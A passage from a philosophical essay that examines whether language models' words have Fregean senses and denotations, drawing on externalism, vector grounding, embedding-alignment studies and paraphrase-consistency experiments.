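The low scores that Xu and colleagues found don't show that the text-only models' words lacked denotations. A person born without a sense of smell might rate "flower" very low for smell, but her word would still denote flowers. The higher scores after further training don't show that the words had acquired denotations either, because that training changed the relations among the model's words without giving it anything to smell or touch.

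### Colour words without colour vision

People blind from birth learn colour words without seeing colours. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. Xie and Alanwar, however, report that people born blind agree with sighted people about most aspects of animals' appearance but differ on colour, the aspect they learn least well from language.

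These findings are compatible, because someone can know that orange is closer to red than to blue without knowing the colour of a particular animal. Conversation probably teaches how colours relate more reliably than it teaches the colours of animals, since people who can all see an animal have little reason to mention its colour.

Blind people have sources of knowledge that a text-only model lacks. As Xu and colleagues point out, touch and other senses give them some of the knowledge that sight provides. They also talk to people about objects that both of them can handle. But blind people show that someone can use colour words without having seen what they denote. If a woman born blind asks whether her shirt is red, she is asking about red. If she is mistaken about which animals are red, that is because her word "red" denotes the same colour as everyone else's, and her belief about that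 colour is false.

Colour blindness shows that denotation doesn't require a close structural match. In Kawakita and colleagues' study, the computer could match only 7.5 per cent of colours between people with red-green colour blindness and people with typical vision. If a word denoted a colour by having the right place in a structure of similarities, most of the colour-blind participants' colour words would denote the wrong colours or none. But a colour-blind man who calls a green door red says something false, which he couldn't do if his "red" denoted whatever colour best fitted his own judgements. His words presumably denote what they do because of their history in a community of speakers, which the next section considers.

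### Translating between two models' vectors

A structural match might still be sufficient for denotation, even if it isn't necessary. Ninety-three colours are a small part of a language, and a holist can hope that the whole language has so few symmetries that only one assignment of words to things fits. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They studied models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. Two such models usually give the same passage completely different vectors, and the researchers wanted to translate one model's vectors into the other's without any examples of vectors known to come from the same passage.

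They gave each model a million short passages, with no overlap between the two sets, and trained a neural network to translate between the resulting vectors. They trained a second network to distinguish the translations from genuine vectors, and the translator learned to produce vectors that the second network classified as genuine. Because a translator could still produce realistic vectors that belonged to the wrong passages, the researchers also required that translating a vector into the other space and back return roughly the original, and that vectors similar before translation remain similar afterwards.

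Jha and colleagues then tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new passages. The genuine vector nearest to a translation was the right one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of models. A few pairs were so alike that they needed no translation, but for most pairs the vector nearest to an untranslated one was almost never the right match. The method was less reliable on text unlike its training material, and the success rate for one pair fell to 1 per cent on hospital records. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

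This is strong evidence against the worry that a language has many symmetries like the exchange of "big" and "small". If the vectors had many such symmetries, the translator would often have settled on a consistent but wrong translation. But the result doesn't bear on Newman's objection, because both sets of vectors come from text, and the translator could have succeeded even if no word in those texts denoted anything. Jha and colleagues restrict their conjecture to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

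### Søgaard's argument from alignment to denotation

Søgaard thinks results like these support a form of denotation. He uses "inferential semantics" for the relations between pieces of text and "referential semantics" for the relation between words and the world. Referential semantics has a weak form, in which words correspond to some representation of the world, such as measurements of brain activity or the vectors of a model trained on images, and a strong form, in which they correspond to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak form.

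He sorts the debate about language models into five positions and adds a sixth of his own:

| Position | Inferential semantics | Source of referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | None |
| 3 | Yes | Similarity between the model's structure and the world's |
| 4 | Yes | Chains of communication that include the model |
| 5 | Yes | Such chains, but only for chatbots trained with human feedback |
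| 6 | Yes | Both structural similarity and chains of communication |

Søgaard attributes the first position to Searle and to Bender and Koller, and the second to Piantadosi and Hill, who identify meaning with conceptual role. He suspects that the first two positions hardly differ. A model is too small to memorise most of its training text, so it has to draw inferences to predict what it hasn't memorised, and he doubts that anyone really denies this.

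Søgaard's argument for going beyond the second position starts from translation. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning vectors learned from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if models had only inferential semantics, so they must have more.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is doubtful. A bilingual dictionary pairs words with words. We can extract one if the relations among English words resemble those among, say, French words, and relations among words are what Søgaard means by inferential semantics. He could reply that the two languages resemble each other because their speakers talk about the same world. The shared world is surely part of the cause, but that doesn't show that the resemblance determines what the words denote.

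Alignment between words and images is better evidence, because images are at least not text. Søgaard describes experiments in which models of language and models of vision, trained on separate data for different tasks, had structures similar enough to align "with very little supervision". But a person who supplies even a few correct pairs of words and pictures has already decided that pictures are the right target and connected some of the words to them. The result resembles Harnad's proposal for grounding a few words directly.

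Søgaard answers Newman in a footnote, saying that the correspondence between a model and what its words refer to isn't trivial because distance is always measured by the cosine. This settles the distances between the model's vectors, but Newman's objection relies on the freedom to choose the relation among things outside the model. Hues have no cosines until someone represents them by vectors, and there are many ways to do that. Søgaard adds that the correspondence is only approximate, which if anything lets more sets of possible referents fit. He also says that the relations in a model's picture of the world are by definition interpretable, meaning that people can recognise them as, for example, distance in time or being a kind of something. But people do this using words that already denote those relations.

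His more promising answer comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a structural correspondence gives a system's internal states content if it directly explains why the system succeeds. This excludes the teapot, the Tuesday and the number 9, because the distances stipulated between them don't explain a model's performance. Søgaard cites studies in which models did better on various tasks the more closely their structure matched that of models for other languages or of databases of facts. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on what people find simplest. Even so, Shea's condition is a reasonable way to separate important relations from unimportant ones, which Newman said structure alone could not do.

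It is less clear that Shea's condition selects hues. The inhabitants of another planet might use "red", "orange" and "blue" for three smells that differ from one another exactly as the three hues do. They might use the rest of their vocabulary accordingly and, by coincidence, have written all the same sentences as people on Earth. A model trained there would have the same vectors as one trained on Earth and would predict text equally well. Its success would depend on a correspondence with smells instead of hues, but only because the writers of its training text were talking about smells. So if Shea's condition selects hues on Earth, it does so partly because of where the model's text came from, which is a fact outside the model.

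This favours the positions that appeal to chains of communication, but Søgaard thinks chains are not enough by themselves. He objects that a model could be part of such a chain and have learned only that capital letters often follow full stops, and that it would be absurd to say this model understood language. He has a similar objection to the fifth position. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that training it with human feedback changes nothing. The versions before and after training are identical, yet according to the fifth position only the second would have referential semantics.

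The objection about identical models is not very strong, because an externalist expects a word's history to affect what it denotes in ways that inspecting the model would not reveal, as with Putnam's two liquids called "water". The objection about capital letters is right about understanding, but Søgaard treats producing meaningful words and understanding them as depending on the same abilities. If the capital-letter model happened to print "door", the word might denote doors, as the characters in Searle's room denote hamburgers, even though the model grasped nothing. A model that has also learned how "red" is related to "orange" and "blue" has learned something that competent speakers know, which may bring it closer to grasping a sense, even if the word would have denoted red anyway.

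## The name "Peano" in a model's output: inherited denotation

When a colour-blind man says "red", the word denotes red because of the community he learned it from, even if he often misjudges which things are red. If a language model's words get their denotations in a similar way, they might denote things even though the model grasps no sense at all, which would be the reverse of sense without denotation.

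This argument relies on externalism, the view that what a word denotes depends partly on history and surroundings, not only on what is in the user's head. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the classic case for it in the 1970s.

### Luke and his one false sentence

Kripke argued against the theory that a name denotes whatever fits the description a speaker connects with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate his objection with a logic student, Luke. Luke first hears of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article, which reads, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The article is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete".

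Luke's word "Peano" denotes Peano, although Luke couldn't tell him apart from Gödel and his only substantive belief about Peano is mistaken. If the word denoted whoever fits that belief, it would denote Gödel and Luke's message would be true. But the message is false, because Peano didn't prove the theorem.

Kripke's explanation is that names pass from speaker to speaker. Somebody first gives the name to a person, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and other people pick it up from there. Let u₀ be a use of the name at the baptism, and let each later use come from someone who learned the name from the use before. If d(u) is what a use denotes, then roughly

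d(u₀) = Peano
d(uₙ₊₁) = d(uₙ), provided the new speaker intends to keep the denotation.

Applying the second line repeatedly takes us from the baptism to Luke's message, whatever false beliefs people held along the way. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that this is idealised, since many words have no single moment of origin.

Descriptions that mention the name "Peano" don't explain how Luke's word denotes Peano. One such description is "the man whose contemporaries called him 'Peano'". If Peano and Gödel had both gone by the name "Georg Kreisel" while they were alive, and people had given them their present names later, this description would not fit Peano, but Luke's word would still denote him. Another is "the man people around me call 'Peano'". It picks out the right man, but only because those people already use the name for him, so it can't explain how the name came to denote him.

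None of this refutes Frege if, as Heck and May think, a sense need not be a description and need not explain the denotation. But Luke's case shows that a speaker can use a name successfully while knowing almost nothing that would identify its bearer.

Putnam's story about two liquids called "water" extends the point to words for kinds of thing. One liquid is the water on Earth, and the other is XYZ, which is found on a planet he calls Twin Earth. People on each planet can truly say, in their own version of English, that there is no water on the other. Mandelkern and Linzen deny that the word changed its meaning when chemists analysed the liquid. They argue that the chemists discovered what water was, which they could not have done if they had merely changed the subject.

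### Ants in the sand

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines an ant that crawls across sand and happens to leave a line resembling Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and Putnam denies that the line depicts him. In Mandelkern and Linzen's adaptation, some ants at a picnic form a pattern that looks exactly like Luke's message. Luke's message is false, but the ants' pattern is neither true nor false, because no chain of uses connects it to Peano.

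Suppose a language model trains on the article Luke read and outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". A sceptic will say that the model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a string doesn't settle what it denotes. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the second claim, but they point out that the strings also have histories, because people wrote them using names they had learned from other people. The model has no access to those histories, but neither does Luke, who wrongly thinks the name goes back to the discoverer of the theorem.

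For Mandelkern and Linzen, the question is whether a model belongs to a speech community in the way that Luke does. They take its apparently ordinary conversation as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that its words denote anything. The conversation is weak evidence by itself, since the ants' pattern also looked ordinary. The model's dependence on earlier uses of the name is a better reason to group it with Luke. If mathematicians had always called Peano something else, the model would have printed something else, but the ants would have walked the same path.

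If the argument works, it also applies to O, Bender and Koller's octopus. When O sends the word "coconut" down the cable, the word denotes coconuts, because O picked it up from islanders who used it for coconuts. Bender and Koller could accept this, since their main claim is that O can't learn what the word denotes.

### Whether the speaker has to intend anything

Kripke requires a new speaker to intend to use a name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and a model may not satisfy this condition. Ostertag (2025) cites the requirement in *Language Models and Externalism*. Kripke includes it because people can also take over a name without its denotation. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his later uses don't denote the emperor. Ostertag calls the view that a name's history is enough without this intention "naïve externalism", and he is right that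 it isn't Kripke's view.

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection and ask how demanding the intention has to be. At most, it is an implicit intention to use the word as others do. It can't be an intention to denote whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke has that intention and still doesn't denote Gödel. It also can't be an explicit thought about one's speech community, because small children use names without having such thoughts. They say it is an open question whether a model can have even the implicit intention, and someone might hold that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own.

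*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* agrees that the intentions can be implicit, and explains them as links between a person's concepts and what she says. Someone in Luke's position acquires a concept of Peano from the article, and that concept explains her later uses of the name. If she also names an aardvark "Peano", a second concept explains her uses of the name for the aardvark. The paper argues that models have no such concepts because they process numerical codes for tokens, and nothing in the codes indicates that they stand for words, let alone what the words denote.

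The paper's main examples are ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the baseball bat, but most people would judge her statement false. So her intention, not the most convenient interpretation, settles which sense of "bat" she used. According to the paper, a model has the same vector for "bat" in either sense. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", there is supposedly no fact about what "bat" means.

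The example of Sita is convincing, but the claim about vectors is true only at the start of a model's computation. Later layers recompute the vector from the surrounding words, as they do for "bank". Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, a language model from Google, in which an ambiguous word's vectors formed separate clusters for its different senses. If a model prints "Kim won't eat the kiwi", they suggest telling the bird from the fruit by looking at the neighbouring words, or at whether the model gives a higher probability to other birds. So a model can have an internal state that distinguishes the two senses and affects what it prints next. This is fairly close to what the paper requires of a person's concepts. It removes the main reason for thinking that "bat" means nothing in the chatbot's answer, though it doesn't amount to an intention to use a word as others do.

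According to the paper, model outputs still seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced them. Readers could give an ant's trail this "ersatz meaning" too. But people learn a great deal by treating a chatbot's sentences as meaningful, and they would learn nothing by treating an ant's trail that way. The obvious explanation is that the chatbot's words depend systematically on how people have used those words, which is what an externalist thinks matters.

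One could also drop the requirement of an intention but keep its purpose, which in Kripke's example is to separate the emperor's name from the aardvark's. When a user asks for pet names and a model suggests "Napoleon", the word is used as a pet's name in the rest of the conversation, so the difference is clear without looking into the model's mind. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes a Kripkean argument of this general kind by the philosopher Koch, according to which at least proper names and certain related terms in a model's text inherit their denotations from the training data through a mechanism that sustains them. Dropping the requirement may be the best option for an externalist, but it revises Kripke's account of how names pass between people.

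### Why "water" doesn't denote oxygen

Ostertag also argues that history can't explain denotation even for human speakers. He starts from the idea that an explanation has to cite a difference. Paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one case in ten. If someone asks why John got paresis when José and Maryan did not, a good answer is that only John had untreated syphilis. But that doesn't explain why John got it when another patient with untreated syphilis did not.

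An externalist can explain why "water" on Earth denotes H₂O and not XYZ by saying that H₂O is part of the word's history and XYZ isn't. But that doesn't explain why the word denotes H₂O and not oxygen. Wherever people have used the word for H₂O, oxygen was there too, so oxygen is equally part of the word's history.

Chemists use "water" in several ways, which is a problem for an externalist who might say that ordinary speakers defer to chemists and that chemists use the word only for pure H₂O. Chemists also ask for a glass of water from the tap, and even in the laboratory, one who needs a warm water bath means something different by the word than one who is measuring the effects of isotopes. If the public defers only to the strictest of these uses, something must determine which uses those are. Ostertag doubts that an externalist can explain this without bringing back the beliefs and abilities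 that history was supposed to replace.

This is a real problem for the claim that causal history alone fixes what words denote, but less of one for the claim that a model can inherit a denotation. People who met Peano also met his left hand, so something besides causal contact must explain why his name denotes the man and not the hand. But Luke didn't have to settle that question, because other speakers had settled it before he read the article. A model trained on human text would be in the same position, since minds may be needed at the start of the chain but not at every link.

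Ostertag grants that a model's words could in principle denote things if models could have the right intentions, or if deferring to other speakers isn't necessary. He doubts that either condition holds. So his disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen is mostly about whether something must have a mind to inherit a name's denotation from earlier speakers.

### An internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the view that history connects words to things. As internalists, they think that words are instructions to a person's cognitive systems and that meaning depends on how those systems represent the world. They also complain that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names like "Peano" and words for natural kinds like "water". It isn't clear what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. "Here" usually denotes the place where the speaker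 is, but a language model has no obvious location. "Us" and "them" depend on whom the speaker has in mind.

A history of use might give a model's word "Turin" its denotation, but no history can give "here" one, because "here" denotes a different place whenever someone uses it somewhere new. This limit on what models can inherit doesn't show that "Peano" denotes nothing in a model's output.

Baggio and Murphy have a more general objection, taken from the British philosopher Peter Strawson, that people, not words, refer. Zalta preferred "denotation" to "reference" because a relation between an expression and an object need not involve a person. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly ask whether a model's words refer and leave aside whether the model does. So Strawson's remark, even if true, doesn't settle whether the word in the output denotes Peano.

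They also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, which became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think its fluency would obviously have no philosophical significance. But an externalist can welcome the example. If both models printed the same sentence containing the name "Peano", and only the Wikipedia model's sentence was about him, the difference would have to come from the history of the training data, because the outputs are the same.

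Baggio and Murphy want "Peano taught in Bologna" to count as false when a model prints it. Otherwise, they worry, people could check a model's summary of scientific papers for truth only by checking some reader's interpretation of it. They propose that the text can be *about* Peano, or electrons, without the model referring to anything. This is sensible, but it concedes most of what Mandelkern and Linzen want. The sentence is false because Peano taught in Turin, so it must somehow pick out Peano, which is what denotation was supposed to do.

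### Photocopies, files and an invented name

The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page of a biography denotes the poet, even though a photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call such meaning derivative, because it depends on the meaning an author gave the original. The copied name would still denote Shakespeare if the page had blown into a faulty copier and nobody had wanted the copy.

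Lederman and Mahowald apply this to a simple program that prints words picked at random from its training texts. Each word is a copy, so "Shakespeare" still denotes Shakespeare. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the sentence as a whole to be meaningless, because its words came together by accident. This is odd on Frege's view, where the senses of the parts, suitably arranged, determine the thought. They think something must connect the words for the sentence to have meaning, and that in a good language model it is sensitivity to whether the training text is intelligible. Such a model prints mostly intelligible sentences when trained on English, but would print gibberish if trained on gibberish.

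*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* answers with another counterfactual. Imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on the same strings would end up with the same internal numbers and print the same things, so the paper concludes that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. However, that community understands the strings, so they are still intelligible and only their meanings have changed. An externalist would expect the same model to inherit different denotations from different communities, just as "water" denotes different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth.

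The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Mandelkern and Linzen. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that existing theories of denotation fit human beings too closely and need revising before anyone applies them to machines. They compare what a system has stored about someone to a file. In their revised theory, which doesn't mention intentions, a name can denote the dominant source of the information in the file. Most of what a model learned in connection with "Peano" ultimately comes from Peano, even if some of it is false, so on this theory the name denotes him.

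*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* raises the problem that many people share a name, such as Muhammad. If the dominant source of a model's information under that name is a famous boxer, then the name denotes the boxer even when the model tells a different Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to the principle as stated, which mentions only information from training. Cappelen and Dever could avoid it by also counting information from the current conversation, which would mostly come from the customer. The paper's more general objection, that an effect need not represent its cause, is correct and is one reason to look for a further condition, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do.

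Inheritance can't account for names a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts using the new name. It chose "Marion Starlight" and described someone born in the 18th century who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly denotes Robespierre. No earlier text uses "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited that denotation.

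They consider whether some human intention could supply the denotation. Human feedback during training doesn't seem essential, because they expect that models without it could do the task well enough. Nor do the developers' intentions, since two teams could build the same model for different purposes. If a computer generates the prompt at random, there are no user intentions behind it. That leaves the reader, and Cappelen and Dever hold that what a system's words mean depends on what an interpreter could come to know from them. But if a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, and it still would not be an English word.

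On a standard theory, people introduce new names by intending to use them for something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take the example as some evidence that models have intentions. They connect it with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. This view doesn't require consciousness or any particular mechanism. They also have some sympathy for the alternative view that invented names don't denote anything.

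A less dramatic explanation is that "Marion Starlight" works like Evans's "Julius", the name for whoever invented the zip. The surrounding text describes a person in words that already have denotations, and the name denotes whoever fits. If so, the invented name is the opposite of "Peano" in Luke's message, since it gets its denotation through a description and therefore through something like a sense. But the description has to fit only one person, and much of it also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre. If the name definitely denotes Robespierre, that may be because something inside the model selected him before the model produced the description.

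### Two conditions for a vector

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether a model's internal vectors, rather than the words in its output, can be about things in the world independently of how people interpret them. This is Harnad's symbol grounding problem applied to systems that compute with vectors. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links to the senses and links between words, and argue that only the connection between a representation and what it represents is essential to the problem.

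They give two conditions for it. The first is that an internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of intermediate causes. In the simplest version, a state s carries information about a fact F if

P(F | s) > P(F),

so that F is more likely given that the system is in that state. Text can supply this, because people write about what they have seen, measured and done. People rely on similar chains themselves when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books.

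The first condition is too easy to meet. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire, correctly or incorrectly. So Coelho Mollo and Millière add a condition about selection. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but natural selection kept hearts because they pump, so pumping is their function. Similarly, an internal state has the function of carrying certain information if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. Such a state can fail to perform its function, as a heart can, which explains how a representation can be wrong.

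The first version of their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, from 2023, relied mainly on fine-tuning, the further training in which people rate a chatbot's answers. In a 2026 essay on the paper, they still regard fine-tuning as the most straightforward case. Suppose raters mark down the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" because it is false. Training then favours internal states that help the model give the right answer, and which answer is right depends on what Gödel and Peano did.

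One objection is that raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. If every rater thought that Peano had proved the theorem, training would favour the false answer. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* also holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

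The objection seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to a schoolteacher, who corrects pupils according to what the teacher believes. The pupils still learn about Gödel, not about the teacher's opinion of Gödel. The objection is also less relevant when a computer checks the answer, for example by running a program that the model has written and rewarding the model only if the program works. Success then depends on what the program does, not on what anyone believes about it. Such checks are available for programs and proofs, but much less often for the biographies of mathematicians.

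Pretraining, the initial training on predicting text, is harder to defend. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a model's internal states after pretraining represent statistics about which words occur together. If most texts repeated the mistake in Luke's article, pretraining would select a state that tracked the mistake over one that tracked the truth, because the first would predict those texts better. This suggests that the function of such states is to carry information about what people write, which only sometimes coincides with information about the world.

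Coelho Mollo and Millière defend pretraining only tentatively, and mainly for restricted domains like board games. A model that learns to predict legal moves can develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, and researchers have found that such states affect which moves it predicts. Prediction can therefore select for states that track what produced the text. But the sentences people write about Peano don't determine the facts of his life in the way a complete record of legal moves determines the position of the pieces.

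Their theory implies that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels if nothing in its training selected for representing anything else. Connecting a language model to a robot also doesn't give its states new content if the model only translates commands for a separate system. They find recent models that learn from their own movements more interesting, because training can select states for helping the robot act successfully. They also warn that any content a model's states have may not match any human concept. A state that is active when a model prints "Peano" could therefore have content without being about Peano, even if the printed name denotes him.

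### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks externalists and Coelho Mollo and Millière rely too much on the image of a word hooking onto an object. A chain of uses may connect the word "Paris" to the city, but it doesn't explain how a speaker or a model uses the word appropriately in a particular conversation. Rhee therefore describes reference as a "profile", a structured set of ways to identify something, distinguish it from other things, draw conclusions about it and accept corrections. One person may think of Paris as the capital of France and another remember a childhood trip there, but they can still talk about the same city because their profiles overlap enough.

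In a language model, Rhee locates these profiles in patterns spread across many internal numbers. The model scores each possible next token v by a formula such as

z(v) = h · e(v) + b(v),

where h is the vector it has computed from the text so far, e(v) is a vector for the token and b(v) is a constant. After "Paris is the capital of", h is close in direction to the vector for "France", which therefore gets a high score. A passage about Paris, Texas, produces a different h and different scores. No single number stands for Paris, and the word contributes differently in each context.

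This is a useful description of what a model has to do to keep track of a topic. But a profile is more like a sense, or at least a conceptual role, than a denotation. Luke has almost no profile for "Peano", yet his word denotes Peano. And before they knew any chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth could have had the same profile for "water", though their words denoted different liquids. Rhee in effect allows for this, since he says that he is extending the externalist account and that human practice is still what connects a model to the world. So his proposal explains what a system might have in addition to a word's denotation, rather than how the word gets that denotation.

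### How much Luke understands

If a photocopy can contain a name that denotes Shakespeare, having words that denote things is not much of an achievement. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content without understanding language or having a mind. Externalism therefore removes one reason to deny that models understand, which is that their words aren't connected to anything, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

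Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages, including "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that he has joined the speech community and that his word "Peano" denotes Peano. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and readers may credit him with meaning what he writes because they assume he has thoughts and intentions. Ostertag questions whether a model has these.

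Luke knows that "Peano" is the name of a person who did mathematics, so he understands enough to infer that Peano wasn't a river. Putnam thought speakers need some minimal competence of this kind to count as having acquired a word. Someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not learned the word "tiger". Language models easily pass this sort of test, and Mandelkern and Linzen think connections between words are the part of competence that a model is best placed to learn.

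A model trained on many books on logic would also do much better than Luke. It could explain that Peano is known for his axioms for arithmetic, that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem and that the article confused the two. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, its word "Peano" denotes the same thing as Luke's, so denotation can't explain anything it understands that Luke doesn't. For Frege, the natural candidate would be its grasp of the name's sense. But Luke at least intends to talk about whoever the article was about, and nobody has shown that the model intends anything.

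## The morning star and the evening star inside a model

If a model understands more about Peano than Luke does because it grasps the sense of the name, something in the model should have the function that Frege gave to senses.

### Eight properties of a sense

Martin Schüle makes the most direct comparison in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. He lists eight properties that he finds in Frege's account of sense and checks them against a model's vector space:

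1. A sense is a mode of presentation, and anyone who knows the language well enough can grasp it.
2. Every well-formed name has a sense.
3. A word can have a sense without a denotation.
4. A word with a denotation can have several senses.
5. Many people can share a sense.
6. In any one context, a word always has the same sense.
7. A sentence has a sense, which is a thought, but may lack a truth value.
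8. The senses of the parts of a sentence contribute to the sense of the whole.

Schüle thinks the vectors fit nearly all of this. A model computes a vector for "Odysseus" as readily as for "Venus", and the same text always produces the same vector. Anyone with access to the model can inspect the vector, so it isn't private like what Frege called ideas. Schüle says only the first property might be contested, because someone could deny that a model is competent in a language, but he thinks Frege's standard of competence was fairly low. He doesn't claim the vectors are exactly what Frege meant.

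Frege's point was that one object can have several names that differ in sense, as Venus does, though each name should ideally have only one sense. A model that gives "bank" different vectors in contexts about rivers and about money only separates the word's lexical senses, so the fourth property isn't quite Frege's.

A bigger problem is that the spelling of a word has almost all of these properties too. Every name has a spelling, including "Odysseus". Many people share the same spelling, it stays the same in any one context, and the spelling of a sentence depends on the spellings of its words. But a spelling is not a sense, because it doesn't present anything. So the comparison depends almost entirely on the first property, and in particular on whether a vector is a mode of presentation. Schüle's list also leaves out two of the main jobs Frege gave to senses, determining denotation and explaining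 how a true identity statement can be informative.

Schüle also suggests that models treat words as though they were always in reported speech. In a text-only model, he says, words can lead directly only to other words, and Frege held that in reported speech, such as after "believes that", a word denotes its usual sense instead of its usual object. This would give the model a place in Frege's theory, but a word that denotes another word is like a word in quotation marks, and Frege distinguished quoting people's words from reporting what they said. A word in reported speech must also already have a usual sense to denote, and whether a model's words have senses is the question at issue.

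The suggestion also implies that a model could not use the identity to get from "The morning star has clouds" to "The evening star has clouds", because it would treat every sentence as reported speech, where the two names for Venus aren't interchangeable. This looks false, since current models routinely draw conclusions like this.

### One word, many vectors

For Frege, "Venus" has the same sense in "Venus is bright tonight" and "The probe landed on Venus". In a transformer, the word's vector differs between the two sentences. Schüle's sixth property allows this because it requires the same sense only within one context. But taken strictly, it would give a word a new sense in almost every sentence, so the word could change sense between an argument's premise and its conclusion.

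We could reasonably take the sense of "Venus" to be whatever its many vectors have in common, perhaps their average or the region they occupy, but we would have to decide which differences to ignore. The sense still changes from sentence to sentence if we ignore too few. If we ignore too many, "the morning star" and "the evening star" may have the same sense, because people write similar things about both.

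*A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) keeps the contextual states separate and treats each one as a presentation of an object. It represents the two names for Venus as two points, h and p. When the names are discovered to refer to the same planet, an equivalence, h ≃ p, is added, and the denotation of each name is the whole class of points equivalent to it. This gives two senses and one denotation, much as SNePS did with two nodes and a third for the identity. But since a class of a model's internal states is not a planet, the construction records that the two names share a denotation and leaves open what that denotation is.

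Vectors also differ between models, while a sense is supposed to be shared between speakers. Schüle expects large models trained on enough data to arrive at similar representations. His evidence is that they all give the same answer when asked for the capital of France, but this is evidence about their output. Jha and colleagues have translated between models' vectors, which is better evidence, though it suggests that the models share a pattern of relations among vectors, not the individual vectors. Schüle would accept that, since he says a single vector is only a bunch of numbers and represents something only together with the others.

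Nobody has shown that such a pattern determines a denotation. A model trained on text from the imaginary planet where people use colour words for smells would have the same vectors as one trained here. Words with the same Fregean sense can't denote different things, so a vector could be at most part of a sense, and the rest would depend on where the model's training text came from.

### The same question in other words

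Senses should also affect behaviour. If two sentences have the same sense, Frege thinks that nobody who understands both can accept one and reject the other. If they differ in sense, a person may well do so, even when they are about the same thing. So a machine with senses should give the same answer when only the wording changes, and be able to give different answers when the sense changes.

Most experiments concern wording. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 simple factual questions. They also had it paraphrase the questions in English or translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, and then asked it its own versions. Because the model wrote the new versions itself, an inconsistent answer couldn't be due to someone else's opinion about which questions mean the same. If rᵢ is the answer to question i and rᵢ* is the answer to the reworded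 question, consistency is

C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*),

where f is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't. The answers need not be right. A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German is wrong twice but consistent.

When the model paraphrased questions about Olympic downhill skiing in English, its answers to the original and the paraphrase agreed 61.5 per cent of the time. When it was asked the identical question twice, its answers agreed 88.9 per cent of the time, so randomness in the output explains only part of the inconsistency. For example, it named Brigitte Oertli in answer to one question and Karin Dedler in answer to its own paraphrase. It got fewer than 38 per cent of the downhill questions right, so many of its answers were presumably guesses, and the wording affected which guess it made.

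Ohmer and colleagues call this "multisense consistency", though they admit that they use "sense" loosely, because different expressions can have the same Fregean sense. For Frege, a faithful translation keeps the sense, so these tests probably changed only the wording. That makes the failures more telling, because different answers might have been rational if the senses had differed. If the senses were the same, something else must have influenced the answers. This doesn't prove that the model had no senses, because people's answers to survey questions also depend on the wording. The model tested, GPT-3.5, is also several generations old.

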